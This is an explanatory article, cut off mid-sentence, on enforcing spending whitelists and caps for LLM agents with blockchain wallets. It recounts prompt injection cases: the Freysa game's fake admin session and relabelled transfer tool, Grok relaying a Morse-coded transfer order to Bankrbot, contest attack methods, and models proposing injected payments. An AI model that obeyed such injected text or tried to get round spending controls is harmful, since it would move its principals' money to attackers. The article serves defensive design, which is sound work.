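# Spending whitelists and caps that an LLM agent cannot override

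## How an AI agent spends money on a blockchain

An on-chain spending limit is a rule, stored as code on a blockchain, that restricts what an AI agent can do with the money in an account. The usual rules are whitelists and caps. A whitelist, which many sources call an "allowlist", names the only payees, contracts, functions or tokens the agent may use. A cap limits how much value can leave the account per transaction or per period. People want these rules because a large language model (LLM) chooses the payments, and a stranger who gets text into the model's input can sometimes change what it chooses.

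A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep in agreement, with no bank in charge. Ethereum is a blockchain that records balances and runs programs. Every computer that checks the ledger runs those programs in the same environment, the Ethereum Virtual Machine (EVM), and arrives at the same result.

An LLM agent is a language model in a loop with tools. The model reads text and picks a tool and its inputs, the surrounding software runs the tool, and the result goes back to the model as more text. Once the tools include a wallet, the agent can become what *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls an autonomous financial agent. Such an agent holds funds or payment credentials, plans and carries out transactions, deals with outside systems such as exchanges, and needs no human approval for each payment. The definition excludes trading bots that follow fixed rules and assistants that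 wait for a person to press "confirm". *SoK* grades autonomy from Level 0, where the software only advises, to Level 3, where people set goals and nobody reviews individual transactions. A whitelist and a cap are typical of Level 2, where the agent acts alone within a policy and people review its work periodically.

### One payment, from request to settlement

Suppose a small company tells its agent to pay a data supplier's invoice for 40 USDC. USDC is a stablecoin, a token that its issuer promises to redeem for one US dollar. In the simplest arrangement, the company keeps its USDC in an ordinary account, and the agent's software has the key.

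The model produces a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a function, a recipient and an amount. Conventional software turns this into a transaction, so the model never interacts with the blockchain directly. *Model Context Contracts* (2025) describes a common design in which an agent layer passes the user's request to the model, selects a matching function offered through the Model Context Protocol (a standard way of connecting models to tools), and uses that function to call a program on the blockchain. The same layer manages the signing key.

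An agent sometimes pays without a person asking it to. Under x402, a protocol that Coinbase started, a web server can answer an agent's request with the status code 402, "Payment Required", and machine-readable payment instructions. The agent pays and repeats its request. The text that prompts the payment then comes from the party who will receive the money.

Next the software fills in a transaction. Ethereum's documentation page *Transactions* lists fields for a sender, a receiving address, an amount of ether (Ethereum's own currency), a counter that stops anyone from replaying an old transaction, limits on the fee, and arbitrary data. There is no field for dollars. USDC exists on Ethereum as a smart contract, a program at a blockchain address with its own stored data, here a table of who owns how many tokens. To pay 40 USDC, the company's account has to call that program to change the table.

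The request goes into the data field, and programmers call its contents calldata. The first four bytes are the function selector, a short code computed from a hash of the function's name and argument types, and the arguments follow in blocks of 32 bytes. For the supplier's invoice the main fields look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Receiving address | the USDC contract |
| Ether amount | 0 |
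| Calldata, first 4 bytes | a9059cbb, the selector for "transfer" |
| Calldata, next 32 bytes | the supplier's address, with zeros in front |
| Calldata, last 32 bytes | 40,000,000 (2625a00 in hexadecimal) |

In the table, the transaction's receiving address is the token contract. The supplier appears only inside the calldata, so enforcing a rule about payees requires reading the calldata too. The amount is forty million because the USDC contract uses millionths of a token as its unit. Anyone who looks at the raw calldata before approving it sees 136 hexadecimal characters. Ethereum's developers call approving it unread "blind signing", and some wallets now translate calldata into plain sentences.

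The sender then signs the transaction with a private key, a secret number 64 hexadecimal characters long. Software derives a public key from the private key, and the account's address from the public key. Signing combines the private key with the transaction to give a value that anyone can check against the address and that nobody can produce without the key. The documentation describes ordinary accounts as managed by humans, but the check is a calculation that doesn't depend on who signed, so a signature from an agent's script is as valid as one from the company's treasurer.

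The software broadcasts the signed transaction, which joins a public pool of pending ones. A validator, one of the computers that assemble new blocks of the ledger, picks it from the pool. The EVM then runs the USDC contract's transfer function. If the sender has enough tokens, the code subtracts 40 USDC from the sender's row of the table and adds it to the recipient's. If a check in the code fails, the EVM can revert the call, which undoes everything the call changed.

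Ethereum charges the sender for this computation, which it measures in units of gas. *Gas and fees* gives the fee as the gas used multiplied by the sum of a base fee and a tip to the validator. A plain transfer of ether uses 21,000 units, so at a base fee of 10 gwei (billionths of an ether) and a tip of 2 gwei it costs 252,000 gwei, or 0.000252 ether. A token transfer uses more gas because it runs contract code and writes to storage. The sender owes the fee in ether even when the transaction fails.

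As more blocks follow, the network marks the block containing the payment as "justified" and then "finalized". Changing a finalized block would take an attack on the whole network costing many billions of dollars. The payment has now settled, and the supplier has its 40 USDC.

A payer sends tokens with a transfer, but an exchange's contract generally takes them from the customer. To do so, it needs a token approval, which is a standing permission for another address to take tokens. *ERC-20* (Vogelsteller and Buterin, 2015), the standard that most Ethereum tokens follow, defines the functions involved. The owner calls "approve" to name a spender and an amount, anyone can call "allowance" to look up how much of it is left, and the spender calls "transferFrom" to take tokens, in one or more withdrawals, up to that amount. The permission lasts until the spender uses it up or the owner overwrites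 it with a new amount. After an agent signs an approval, which itself moves no tokens, the spender can take them weeks later in a transaction that the agent had no part in.

### The key that can do everything, and the account that has no key

In that story the agent's software held the private key of an ordinary account, which Ethereum calls an "externally owned account". Whoever has that key can send the entire balance to anyone, or approve any address to take it. The account has no place to set a limit such as "no more than 500 a day". The network checks that a transaction has a valid signature, the right counter and enough ether for the fee, but not what it is for. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) describes this kind of signing power as a bearer asset. A web service can issue a password that works only for certain functions and withdraw it later, but the key to an ordinary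 account gives full control to anyone who has it, including a thief with a copy.

A contract account is a smart contract that holds money. It has an address and a balance like any other account, but *Ethereum accounts* notes that it has no private key. Its funds move only as its program allows. The program can be written to require three signatures for a large payment and one for a small one, or to block all payments on Sundays.

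A contract account cannot start a transaction, so something else has to call it. An agent can do this in two ways. Its software can control a small ordinary account and send a transaction from there to the contract account, requesting a payment. *EIP-4337* (Buterin, Weiss and colleagues, 2021) proposed the other way, which the community has widely adopted, according to OpenZeppelin's *Account Abstraction*. The agent signs a message called a UserOperation. An intermediary, the bundler, packs several of these into one transaction and sends it to a shared contract, the EntryPoint. The EntryPoint first calls the contract account to validate each message, normally by checking the signature, and then sends the account the calldata to execute in a second pass. A third party can pay the gas fee. Either way, the contract account's own code runs before any money leaves it.

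Since 2025, an ordinary account has also been able to point to a contract's code and behave like a contract account, through an upgrade called EIP-7702. But it keeps its private key, and whoever holds that key can change or clear the pointer. Below, "contract account" means an account without such a key.

Because a program controls the money in a contract account, different keys can have different powers. The agent key signs the agent's transactions and has limited authority over the account. The owner key can withdraw funds freely and change the rules. Safe, a widely used contract account, offers a version of this. According to Safe's *Set up and use spending limits*, the spender "can be anyone: a bot, a teammate, or an external wallet", but only the account's signers, who in effect hold the owner key, can change the limit. A request for more than the remaining allowance needs the signers'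 approval, like any other transaction. MetaMask's *Use spending limit scopes* describes a similar arrangement, with token limits that reset every period.

The owner sets up the spending limit with two calls. In Safe's *AI agent with a spending limit for a treasury*, the first call registers the agent's address as a delegate. The second sets its allowance by specifying a token, an amount of 1,000,000 and a reset time of 1,440 minutes, which comes to 1 USDC a day. The guide's closing sentence gives the limit as 10 USDC a day. That error is harmless in a tutorial, but the EVM enforces the number in the code, so an extra zero there would raise the cap tenfold.

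An owner can also prevent the agent from spending on its own. Safe's *Human approval for AI agent actions* recommends making the agent one of several signers and requiring at least one person to sign as well. Collecting the signatures can take minutes or hours, which may be fine for a treasury that moves money once a week but is too slow for an agent that buys data by the request.

### Why a mistake costs more than with a bank card

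A bank can decline a card payment, and the cardholder can dispute it afterwards and often get the money back. A public blockchain has no intermediary to do this. If the agent pays the wrong address, the company can do little more than ask the recipient to return the money. Algithami contrasts a wrong blockchain transaction, which can mean a permanent loss, with a wrong call to a weather service, which returns bad information. He adds that the environment is hostile by default, because anyone can watch pending transactions and profit by getting their own processed first.

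The agent's inputs are just as open. In a prompt injection attack, the model treats text it should only read as an instruction. The attack is indirect when the attacker has no access to the system and plants the text where the agent will find it, such as on a web page or in an invoice. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that a database can keep commands and data apart, but a language model predicts the next token (a fragment of text, not a crypto token) from all the text before it, so the developer's instructions and a stranger's arrive in the same stream. He thinks developers may never fully fix this, and advises them to assume that an attacker could get direct use of whatever tools the model has. If the agent controls an ordinary account, the attacker could then spend the whole balance.

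*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public contest in which 464 participants made 272,000 indirect prompt injection attempts against 13 leading models and succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a newer benchmark, *INFUSE* (2026), an LLM judge counted 19.6% of attack runs as successful, and a rule-based check counted 15.4%. The contest and the benchmark used different attacks and tasks, so the higher rates in *INFUSE* don't show that models have become more vulnerable. These rates also don't measure thefts from wallets, although the security company Gray Swan's recurring contests now include unwanted financial transactions among the attacker's goals, according to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

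Even if each attack has a low chance of success, an attacker who can easily repeat it may eventually succeed. If attempts were independent, 200 of them at a 0.5% success rate would give the attacker about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

On a blockchain, an attacker can also reach the agent through its wallet. *Introduction to smart contracts* explains that anyone who can pay the gas may deploy a smart contract, and a new token is one such contract. Vogelsteller and Buterin's token standard doesn't require the recipient to accept a transfer, and it allows any text as the token's name and symbol. A stranger can therefore create a token named USDC, or one whose name is a message to the agent, and send some to the company's account, where the agent will read the name when it lists its holdings.

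### The example wallet

The sections that follow use one account for their illustrations. It belongs to the company with the data supplier, and it is a contract account on Ethereum with these contents and rules:

- It holds 10,000 USDC.
- The agent may pay two whitelisted payees, the data supplier and a cloud-computing provider.
- It may trade on one whitelisted exchange.
- No single payment may exceed 100 USDC.
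- No more than 500 USDC may leave the account in a day. USDC that goes to the exchange counts.

The agent's software holds the agent key. The company's director keeps the owner key on a device the agent cannot reach. With the owner key, the director can withdraw all the funds, add a payee or raise a cap. Gas fees do not count toward either cap, because the network charges them in ether and both caps are in USDC.

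The wallet has both a whitelist and caps because each blocks payments that the other would allow. Safe's spending limits, for example, cap the amount per token but don't restrict the recipient. In Safe's sample code for agents, the allowance goes to the agent's own address, an ordinary account with no rules. With only a whitelist, a forged invoice could lead the agent to send the supplier the full 10,000 USDC in one payment.

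Under these rules, the 40 USDC invoice should go through. A payment of 150 USDC to the same supplier would break the per-payment cap. Six payments of 90 USDC in one day would each be under that cap, but the sixth would break the daily cap by bringing the total to 540 USDC. A payment of 1 USDC to an address that the agent found in an email would break the whitelist, regardless of the reason given in the email.

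## Rules the model is asked to follow and rules it cannot break

The company could write its 100 USDC cap as a sentence in the agent's prompt or as a line of code in the contract account. Both versions allow the agent to pay its 40 USDC invoices, so on most days nobody would notice the difference. The choice matters when text in the model's input leads it to attempt a payment above the cap.

A soft constraint is a rule that works only if the model follows it, such as a sentence in its prompt. A hard constraint is a rule enforced on the agent's transactions by code that the model can neither change nor bypass. A limit written in code is still soft if the model can edit the file that stores it or send money through another tool that the limit doesn't cover.

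To test a rule, assume the model is compromised, meaning an attacker chooses its every output. The rule is hard if no sequence of outputs can cause a transaction that breaks it to take effect. Otherwise the rule is soft, because it depends on the model's good behavior. A compromised model may sign a forbidden payment and send it to the network, but the rule still holds if the payment then fails. The test ignores how likely an attacker is to gain this much control, so the company can't use it to estimate how often to expect trouble.

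### One rule in four places

Take the rule "never pay more than 100 USDC", and suppose an attacker wants the agent to pay 5,000.

If the rule is in the prompt, an attacker only needs to get the model to make one bad tool call, and the text used to do this can arrive in an invoice. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which reports on a public contest in attacking agents, describes several common methods. Some attackers imitate the developer's instructions and add an exception to one rule. Others insert text that looks like the model's own reasoning and ends by approving the request, or pretend that the session has restarted under different terms.

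The company could instead have a second model review each payment. The attacker would then need a bad tool call from one model and an approval from the other. How much harder that is depends on whether the two models fail on the same attacks. If each failed 1% of the time, both would fail once in 10,000 attempts if their failures were independent, but once in 100 if the same texts fooled both. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* found that attacks often transferred between models, especially between models from the same developer. Hiding the invoice from the reviewer helps, but a compromised first model can still write whatever the reviewer does read. Reviewers do catch some bad payments (a later section compares them with other checks), but the constraint remains soft. A reviewer is also an odd choice for this rule, because ordinary code can compare two numbers without error.

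That comparison could go in the agent's own program, between the model's tool call and the signature. The code checks only the amount, so no wording in an invoice can affect it, and the attacker has to find a way around it. An agent with a general-purpose tool, such as a command line, might be able to edit the limit, or to read the agent key from the disk and sign a payment without the program. The check might also cover transfers but not token approvals, and an approval would let the attacker collect the 5,000 USDC later. If the model has only a few narrow tools and none of them can reach the key, the check may be hard, but the company can't know that without examining everything else the agent can do.

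Finally, the rule can be in the code of the contract account, where the agent can't change it. If the agent signs a payment of 5,000 USDC that breaks the rule, the EVM reverts it. The same happens if an attacker steals the agent key and signs the payment. To break the rule, the attacker needs the owner key or a bug in the account's code. A wallet company can also run such a check on its own systems, though attackers can then target those systems too. In MetaMask's *Trading modes*, for example, the software applies a whitelist of addresses and a rolling 24-hour limit before a transaction can proceed.

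A hard constraint guarantees only what its code checks. Code that enforces "never pay more than 100 USDC" on each payment still allows fifty payments of 100 USDC, so the example wallet also has a daily cap.

### The Freysa game

On 22 November 2024, a project called Freysa opened what it described as the world's first adversarial agent game. Players paid to send messages to an LLM that could transfer a pool of ether to the sender. According to The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024), the prompt defined sending the money as failure, whatever anyone said, and included the line "This rule and system cannot change under any circumstances." The first message cost $10, the price rose by 0.78% with each message, and 70% of the fees went into the pool.

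Willison (2024) points out in *0xfreysa/agent* that the prompt and source code were public, so players knew exactly which rule they had to overcome. One player claimed to be a security auditor, and another told the model that releasing the money would build trust between humans and AI, but neither got anything. A player called p0pular.eth won after 482 messages from 195 players, when a message cost $444.36. The Block puts the prize at $47,316.05, and Willison puts it at around $45,000.

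The winning message got around the rule without arguing against it. It imitated the start of a new administrative session, described the transfer tool as the one for *incoming* money, and offered the treasury a $100 donation. The model called the tool to accept the donation, and the tool's code, which had not changed, sent the pool to the player.

Freysa's makers deliberately left the model able to release the money, because they wanted a prize that somebody could win and a hard constraint would have made that impossible. The game still shows that a prohibition in the prompt gives little protection when the model has access to the forbidden tool. The model failed on only one of 482 messages, or about 0.2%, but that one failure lost the whole pool.

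### Two losses at Bankr

The service Bankr makes crypto trades and transfers from plain-language instructions, including public posts on the social network X addressed to its bot, Bankrbot. It automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with the bot, so Grok, the chatbot of the AI company xAI, has one. By March 2025, Grok's wallet had collected a good deal of money, mainly from trading fees on DRB, which Bankless described as the main unofficial Grok token. Bankr then stopped its bot from responding to Grok. Bankr's founder, who uses the name 0xDeployer, explained that Grok was "not built to responsibly manage its own wallet", according to CoinGlass' *Bankrbot ends Grok's unintentional token creation spree by disabling interactions on X*.

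On 4 May 2026, an attacker took 3 billion DRB from that wallet without stealing a private key. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reconstructs the attack from posts on X, but the attacker's original post had disappeared. The attacker hid a payment instruction in Morse code. Grok decoded it and posted the result in a reply that tagged Bankrbot. Bankrbot treated the reply as a command from the wallet's owner and sent the tokens over Base, a blockchain that also runs the EVM.

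The figure of 3 billion tokens is reliable because Bankr's bot publicly reported the transfer, but the dollar figures are estimates by others. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) gives $150,000 to $200,000, and BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* gives about $174,000 at the time of the transfer. 0xDeployer said that 80% of the funds were returned. A group of DRB holders disputes that the return was friendly, and says the attacker offered to give the money back only after the community had identified him.

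Many reports add that the attacker first gave Grok's wallet a Bankr Club membership token, which unlocked its ability to make transfers, but this part is much less certain. John, in *A Free NFT, a Vanishing Post, and $174K Gone From Grok’s Wallet*, credits the explanation to an X user. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* (2026) qualifies the gift with "reportedly", and CryptoSlate says the attacker found the token already in the wallet. Bankr's own statement, as BeInCrypto quotes it, doesn't mention a membership token and attributes the loss to a prompt injection that got Grok to issue a transfer instruction. The token may still have played a part, because a copy of Bankr's documentation on HivemindOS lists a Bankr Club subscription or prepaid credits as a requirement for using the service. In that case, it worked more like a paid subscription than a safety control. Either way, a stranger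 could apparently supply it, which makes it a poor safeguard.

The old block on Grok's replies should have stopped the transfer. 0xDeployer said that Bankr had hardcoded it in an earlier version of the agent to prevent one language model from injecting instructions into another, but that the block was missing after a complete rewrite. A check in the agent's own program can be lost this way because developers change that program often, and a missing check causes no visible fault until somebody attacks.

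Bankr has since restored the block in a stricter form. Bankr's *Protecting Your Account* now also lists an optional whitelist of recipients and limits on each wallet, which default to $500 per transaction and $500 per rolling 24 hours. Evidently no such limit applied to Grok's wallet on 4 May. At $500 a day, taking $174,000 would have required 348 days.

The second loss came two weeks later, and the press often describes it as a repeat of the first. On 19 May 2026, Bankr announced that an attacker had gained access to 14 Bankr wallets. Bankr paused transactions and promised to reimburse everyone (Bitcoinist, 2026). The total loss is unconfirmed. The Merkle's *Bankr Exploit Exposes AI Trading Risks* (2026) estimates at least $170,000, while Bitcoinist reports that three addresses linked to the attacker held $440,000 and that some users claimed to have lost as much as $150,000 from a single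 wallet.

The cause is disputed. Yu Xian, founder of the blockchain security firm SlowMist, described an attack on the trust between Grok and Bankrbot, much like the one on 4 May. But his post, reproduced by The Merkle, cites a reply from Bankrbot's own account, and an automated bot's explanation of such an attack is weak evidence. Austen Allred, an entrepreneur who lost ether, said he saw no sign of anyone else logging in to his Bankr account, which suggested to Bitcoinist that the attacker had obtained the private keys in some other way. Bankr told victims to abandon the affected wallets, create new ones on a clean device, and check their computers for malware. This advice also fits stolen keys better, because none of it would be necessary if Bankrbot had merely obeyed a malicious post and the keys were still secret.

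The lesson for spending limits depends on how the 14 wallets were breached. A limit in the agent's program could have stopped a payment that began with an injected instruction, but it would not have stopped a thief who had the key to an ordinary account, because the thief wouldn't use the agent's program. Until somebody publishes a proper investigation, the breach is not good evidence about prompt injection.

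### How well models resist

Incidents like these can't give a failure rate, because nobody counts the failed attacks in ordinary use, but public contests do count them. The contest in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents running on 22 models to break their stated policies, across 44 scenarios with simulated tools. They succeeded more than 60,000 times. Every model failed at least once on every kind of violation the organizers targeted.

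Attackers who typed directly to the agent succeeded in 5.7% of sessions, while those who planted text in its data succeeded in 27.1%. For prohibited actions, the category closest to an unauthorized payment, the rates were 4.2% and 36.8%. An agent that pays invoices is exposed to the more successful kind of attack because its job is to read documents from outsiders and act on them.

The organizers then collected 4,700 of the best attacks into a benchmark called ART. With ten attempts at each violation, these attacks got most models to commit nearly all of the violations. Each attack had already worked on at least one model, so this is the success rate of a well-equipped attacker rather than a random stranger.

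The models in that contest are now old. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* reports a newer contest in which attack success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%. This suggests progress, but the rules were different. Attackers could read the conversation before writing their injection, which real attackers usually can't do. But they had only one turn, and in most scenarios an attack counted only if the agent's final answer also hid what had happened. Somebody stealing from a wallet has less need to hide the theft, because the company can't reverse the payment when it finds out. Successes rose roughly in line with attempts throughout the contest, so the participants showed no sign of running out of attacks that worked.

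Models released since then do much better on some tests. Anthropic publishes the most detailed results, including results for repeated attacks. The figures below are for its Claude models and come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, VentureBeat, *Prompt Injection Robustness* and TechFeed.

| Model | Test | Attacker succeeds in one attempt | Attacker succeeds within several attempts |
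|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, very strong attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% (10), 63% (100) |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% (200) |
| Opus 4.6 | Coding, no added safeguards | 0% | 0% (200) |
| Mythos Preview | ART | 0.1% | near zero (100) |
| Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, newer benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% (15) |
| Opus 5 | Gray Swan, newer benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% (15) |

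Claude models did so well on ART that Anthropic replaced it with the newer benchmark, according to TechFeed. OpenAI reports a similar improvement in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), where the share of indirect injections that the model withstood rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, making failures about 18 times rarer. The lower figure matches the 3.77% failure rate for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). OpenAI generated these attacks with GPT-Red, an automated attacker, and also used the GPT-Red approach to train Astra, so people who attack in other ways may succeed more often.

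There is a good case that prompt injection is becoming a smaller problem. A current model would probably ignore the message that won the Freysa game. The most favorable result is in The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, where no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios. That result required a product feature that scans incoming data for hidden instructions and blocks dangerous actions. Without the feature, the attack success rate was 3.7%.

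The calculation in the previous section treated repeated attempts as independent. On that assumption, a 4.7% chance per attempt would give an attacker a 38% chance of success within ten attempts and 99% within a hundred. The table's measured figures for Opus 4.5 were 33.6% and 63%. Repetition still helps an attacker a lot, but less than the calculation predicts, presumably because a model that resists an attack in one scenario tends to resist similar attacks there too.

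### A low failure rate is not a limit on losses

Suppose the company used an ordinary account holding 10,000 USDC and a model that failed on 0.2% of attacks. If each successful attack emptied the account, the average loss would be 20 USDC per attack. Nearly all attacks would cost nothing, but a single one could cost 10,000 USDC. A model that failed half as often would halve the average loss, but the worst case would still be 10,000 USDC.

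With the example wallet's daily cap, an attacker who completely controls the model can move at most 500 USDC out of the account in a day. This limit holds whether the failure rate is 0.2% or 100%, so the company can know the limit without knowing the rate.

A company would also have trouble finding out how often attacks on its agent would succeed. Opus 4.6 failed on none of 200 attempts in a coding environment, but attackers succeeded against the same model 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts in a graphical interface. A company whose agent reads invoices and calls payment tools can't tell from either number how its own agent would fare. Even if no attack succeeds in 129 independent trials, a standard statistical rule puts the true rate anywhere up to about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. That limit assumes the trials are a fair sample of future attacks, which they aren't, because an attacker can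 study the defenses and choose an attack the testers didn't think of.

Many agents can also fail at once. If a thousand companies use the same model, an attacker who finds text that tricks one company's agent can send it to all of them. An insurer covering those companies could then face many claims together, rather than the two a year expected from a 0.2% rate. A cap in each customer's account would still limit each loss.

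Hard constraints can still fail. A contract account's code can have bugs and people can steal owner keys, so the 500 USDC limit is not certain to hold. But these failures require a different kind of attack from a soft constraint, which an attacker can get around with wording alone. The wording of an invoice can't introduce a bug into a contract that is already on the blockchain, or expose a key on a device that the agent can't use.

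A cap doesn't make the model harder to fool. A model that fails often could lose the company 500 USDC a day until the director notices, so a model that resists most attacks is still worth using. Resistance also lowers the attacker's expected return. At a 0.2% success rate, each attempt on the ordinary account has an expected return of 20 USDC, which easily covers the cost of an email. With the daily cap, the expected return on the first day is at most 1 USDC, and less if the whitelist keeps the money from reaching the attacker.

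The model developers don't rely only on a model's resistance to prompt injection. According to The Decoder, OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. In describing OpenAI's safeguards for ChatGPT, Blockchain News compares the agent to a customer-support worker who may issue refunds while a separate system caps the amount. A customer might persuade the worker to issue a refund, but the worker can't raise the cap.

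## The argument that the limit holds under a compromised model

The claim that an attacker in full control of the model can take at most 500 USDC a day from the example wallet rests on an argument with five premises:

1. Every movement of the funds passes through the account's code.
2. The code's verdict depends on the transaction and the chain's state, not on the model's reasoning.
3. The model can neither change the code or its settings nor obtain a stronger key.
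4. The code implements the stated rule.
5. The virtual machine runs the code as specified.

If all five premises are true, anything the model writes leads to no transaction, a transaction that the code refuses, or one that obeys the rule. The rule therefore holds for every output, including those an attacker chose. Each premise can fail, for example through a stolen owner key or a bug in the account's code, but none of them is about how well the model resists attacks.

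### What the premises mean

The example wallet has no private key, so its USDC moves only when the wallet's code calls the USDC contract or when someone with a token approval collects it. An exchange with an approval can collect tokens without running the wallet's code, so the code has to control approvals when it grants them. The agent can request a payment or a trade but not an approval. For a trade, the wallet's code approves the exchange for the exact amount, makes the trade and cancels any approval left over, all in one transaction.

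The code uses only the signature, the payee, the amount, the date and a record of what has already left the account that day. It never receives the prompt, the invoice or the model's explanation. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly recommends this design for AI agents in general, with a check on whether the rules permit an action that ignores why the agent proposed it. An attacker can always find another way to disguise a malicious instruction, but whether a transfer exceeds a dollar limit has a definite answer. The article adds that the request must be structured. If the agent writes "please approve the Acme invoice", the software needs a language model to turn that sentence into a payment, and the check depends on a model again. A blockchain transaction is already structured, with the payee and the amount at fixed positions in the calldata.

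The model may sign anything with the agent key, but it must not be able to raise the cap, install different code or obtain the owner key. In the example wallet, the code accepts a rule change only if it is signed with the owner key, which the agent can't reach.

The fourth premise concerns whether the rule in code matches the rule in English, and one mistyped zero can make them differ. Software can prevent some of these mismatches. *Tether* (2026) describes a monitor for command-line agents. Its policy is written in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and the verified policy compiles directly into the running monitor, so programmers can't introduce an error by rewriting it. They can still verify a policy that isn't the one the company wanted.

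Finally, the EVM has to follow its specification. Many computers run each transaction, so one faulty machine can't force through a payment that the account's code rejects. The USDC contract, which records who owns the tokens, also has to work correctly.

### A proof for the daily cap

An invariant is a statement that stays true the whole time a program runs. Programmers often prove one by induction, showing that it's true at the start and that no single step can make it false.

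The example wallet's code keeps a counter called "spent today". When it receives a request signed with the agent key, it does the following:

1. If a new day has begun since the last accepted request, set "spent today" to zero.
2. Revert if the amount is above 100 USDC or the recipient is not on the whitelist.
3. Revert if "spent today" plus the amount is above 500 USDC.
4. Add the amount to "spent today".
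5. Send the USDC.

The reset is part of the request because a contract can't start a transaction, so it can't clear its own counter at midnight. "Day" here means a calendar day.

The invariant is that "spent today" equals the USDC that has left the account that day at the agent's request, and that it is at most 500. When a day begins, the stored counter may still hold an earlier day's total, but step 1 clears it before the code uses it. In the proof, "spent today" therefore means the value the counter would have after step 1. At the start of the day that value is zero and no USDC has left, so the invariant holds.

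Now suppose both parts are true after some number of transactions, when "spent today" is *s*. There are three possibilities for the next transaction:

- It makes no request with the agent key. The agent moves no USDC, and "spent today" stays at *s*.
- It makes a request that reverts. The EVM undoes every change, so no USDC leaves and "spent today" is still *s*.
- It makes a request for an amount *a* that the code accepts. The code has checked that *s* + *a* ≤ 500. Exactly *a* leaves the account, and "spent today" becomes *s* + *a*.

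Both parts of the invariant still hold in each case, so they hold after every transaction of the day. The amount *a* can't be negative, because the token standard has no negative amounts, so an attacker can't lower the counter by requesting a payment of −400.

In the earlier example of six 90 USDC payments, the counter stands at 450 when the sixth reverts. The attacker can still take another 50 USDC, and after that every payment above zero fails until the next day. Sending all six requests at once doesn't help, because the EVM runs transactions one after another and each check uses the total left by the previous transaction.

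The proof also depends on checking the amount before the money leaves. *Agent Contracts* (2026) describes budgets for the text tokens that a language model consumes, which software can count only after a call to the model has finished. The software can therefore stop an agent that has gone over budget, but can't prevent the call that exceeds the limit.

The proof covers only what the agent key can do. If the director uses the owner key to raise the cap to 800, the same proof gives a limit of 800.

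The proof does not depend on who chose *a* or why, so it holds whether the amounts come from a careful model, an attacker or a random number generator. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) proves a general result of this kind for software that checks an agent's actions. The theorem covers every sequence of actions the agent could propose. Its assumptions concern how the software intercepts and reads those actions, not how the LLM behaves.

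The model's quality still affects whether the agent does its job. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (2026) reports on agents that traded real money. In an internal evaluation, better models raised the rate of correctly built trades from 87% to 96%, and additional checks raised it to 99.9%. The proof that the spending limit holds does not depend on this rate, so it would still apply if only 10% of trades were built correctly.

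### Replacing the model with the attacker

The proof suggests a test for any agent's wallet, which is to assume an attacker controls the model and work out the largest loss they could cause with the agent's key. If the company can bear that loss, it doesn't need to rely on the model to protect the rest of its money.

The attacker can take everything in an ordinary account. With the example wallet, the attacker can only pay the supplier or the cloud provider, or trade on the exchange, up to 500 USDC a day. Some of those transactions might still hurt the company even though they obey every rule. Alqithami draws the same distinction when he classifies agent wallets. He describes the risk of giving an agent a raw private key as "catastrophic loss under compromise", and the risk under on-chain limits as bounded.

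The test has to include indirect powers. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder illustrate this by asking whether a user named O'Hara could access a certain file. The answer depends not only on O'Hara's current permissions but also on whether he can change them, whether he can change who may change them, and so on. An agent key that can't pay more than 500 USDC but can appoint a new owner has no effective limit.

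The trading agents in *Operating-Layer Controls* do fairly well on this test. Their key could submit trades through one function of a contract. According to the contract's documentation, the key could not withdraw funds, change the settings or the owner, or call arbitrary contracts. But other rules, including limits on position size and price slippage, were enforced by off-chain software. An attacker who controlled only the model would still have to get past that software. A thief with a copy of the key could bypass it and would face only the contract's own checks, which apply to both attackers. A company should therefore run the test twice, once with an attacker who dictates the model's outputs and once with an attacker who has the agent key.

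A small experiment in *Proof-Gated Signing* (2026) compared several checks on the same malicious proposal. The researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku a wallet and ten tasks each, six of which contained injected instructions, such as an invoice with an altered address. Most of the injections failed because the models didn't follow them. But both models proposed a deposit to a fake bridge (a service that claims to move tokens between blockchains) that appeared in planted documentation. A whitelist blocked the deposit, as did the paper's own guard, which checks transactions before signing. In a scripted version of the attack, two LLM judges allowed it.

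Haiku also reported trying to follow an instruction to transfer the wallet's ownership, but a safety filter in the agent's software blocked the attempt. The experiment had only 20 runs, and the agents knew they were in a test environment, so it can't show how often models fall for such attacks. It does show two models making the same mistake and a whitelist stopping both.

### The reference monitor

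The argument predates language models. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, advised the US Air Force on how people with different security clearances could share a computer. The usual defenses kept outsiders away from the machine, but Anderson was more worried about a "malicious user" who had legitimate access and could write programs to get at other people's data. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972) explains that this term avoids pointless arguments about motives, because a foreign agent and a disgruntled employee call for the same defense. A compromised model similarly has legitimate access to the wallet, and the defense doesn't depend on whether an attacker, a mistake or the model's own goals caused the bad request.

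Anderson's solution was the reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what its user may do. He set three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking:

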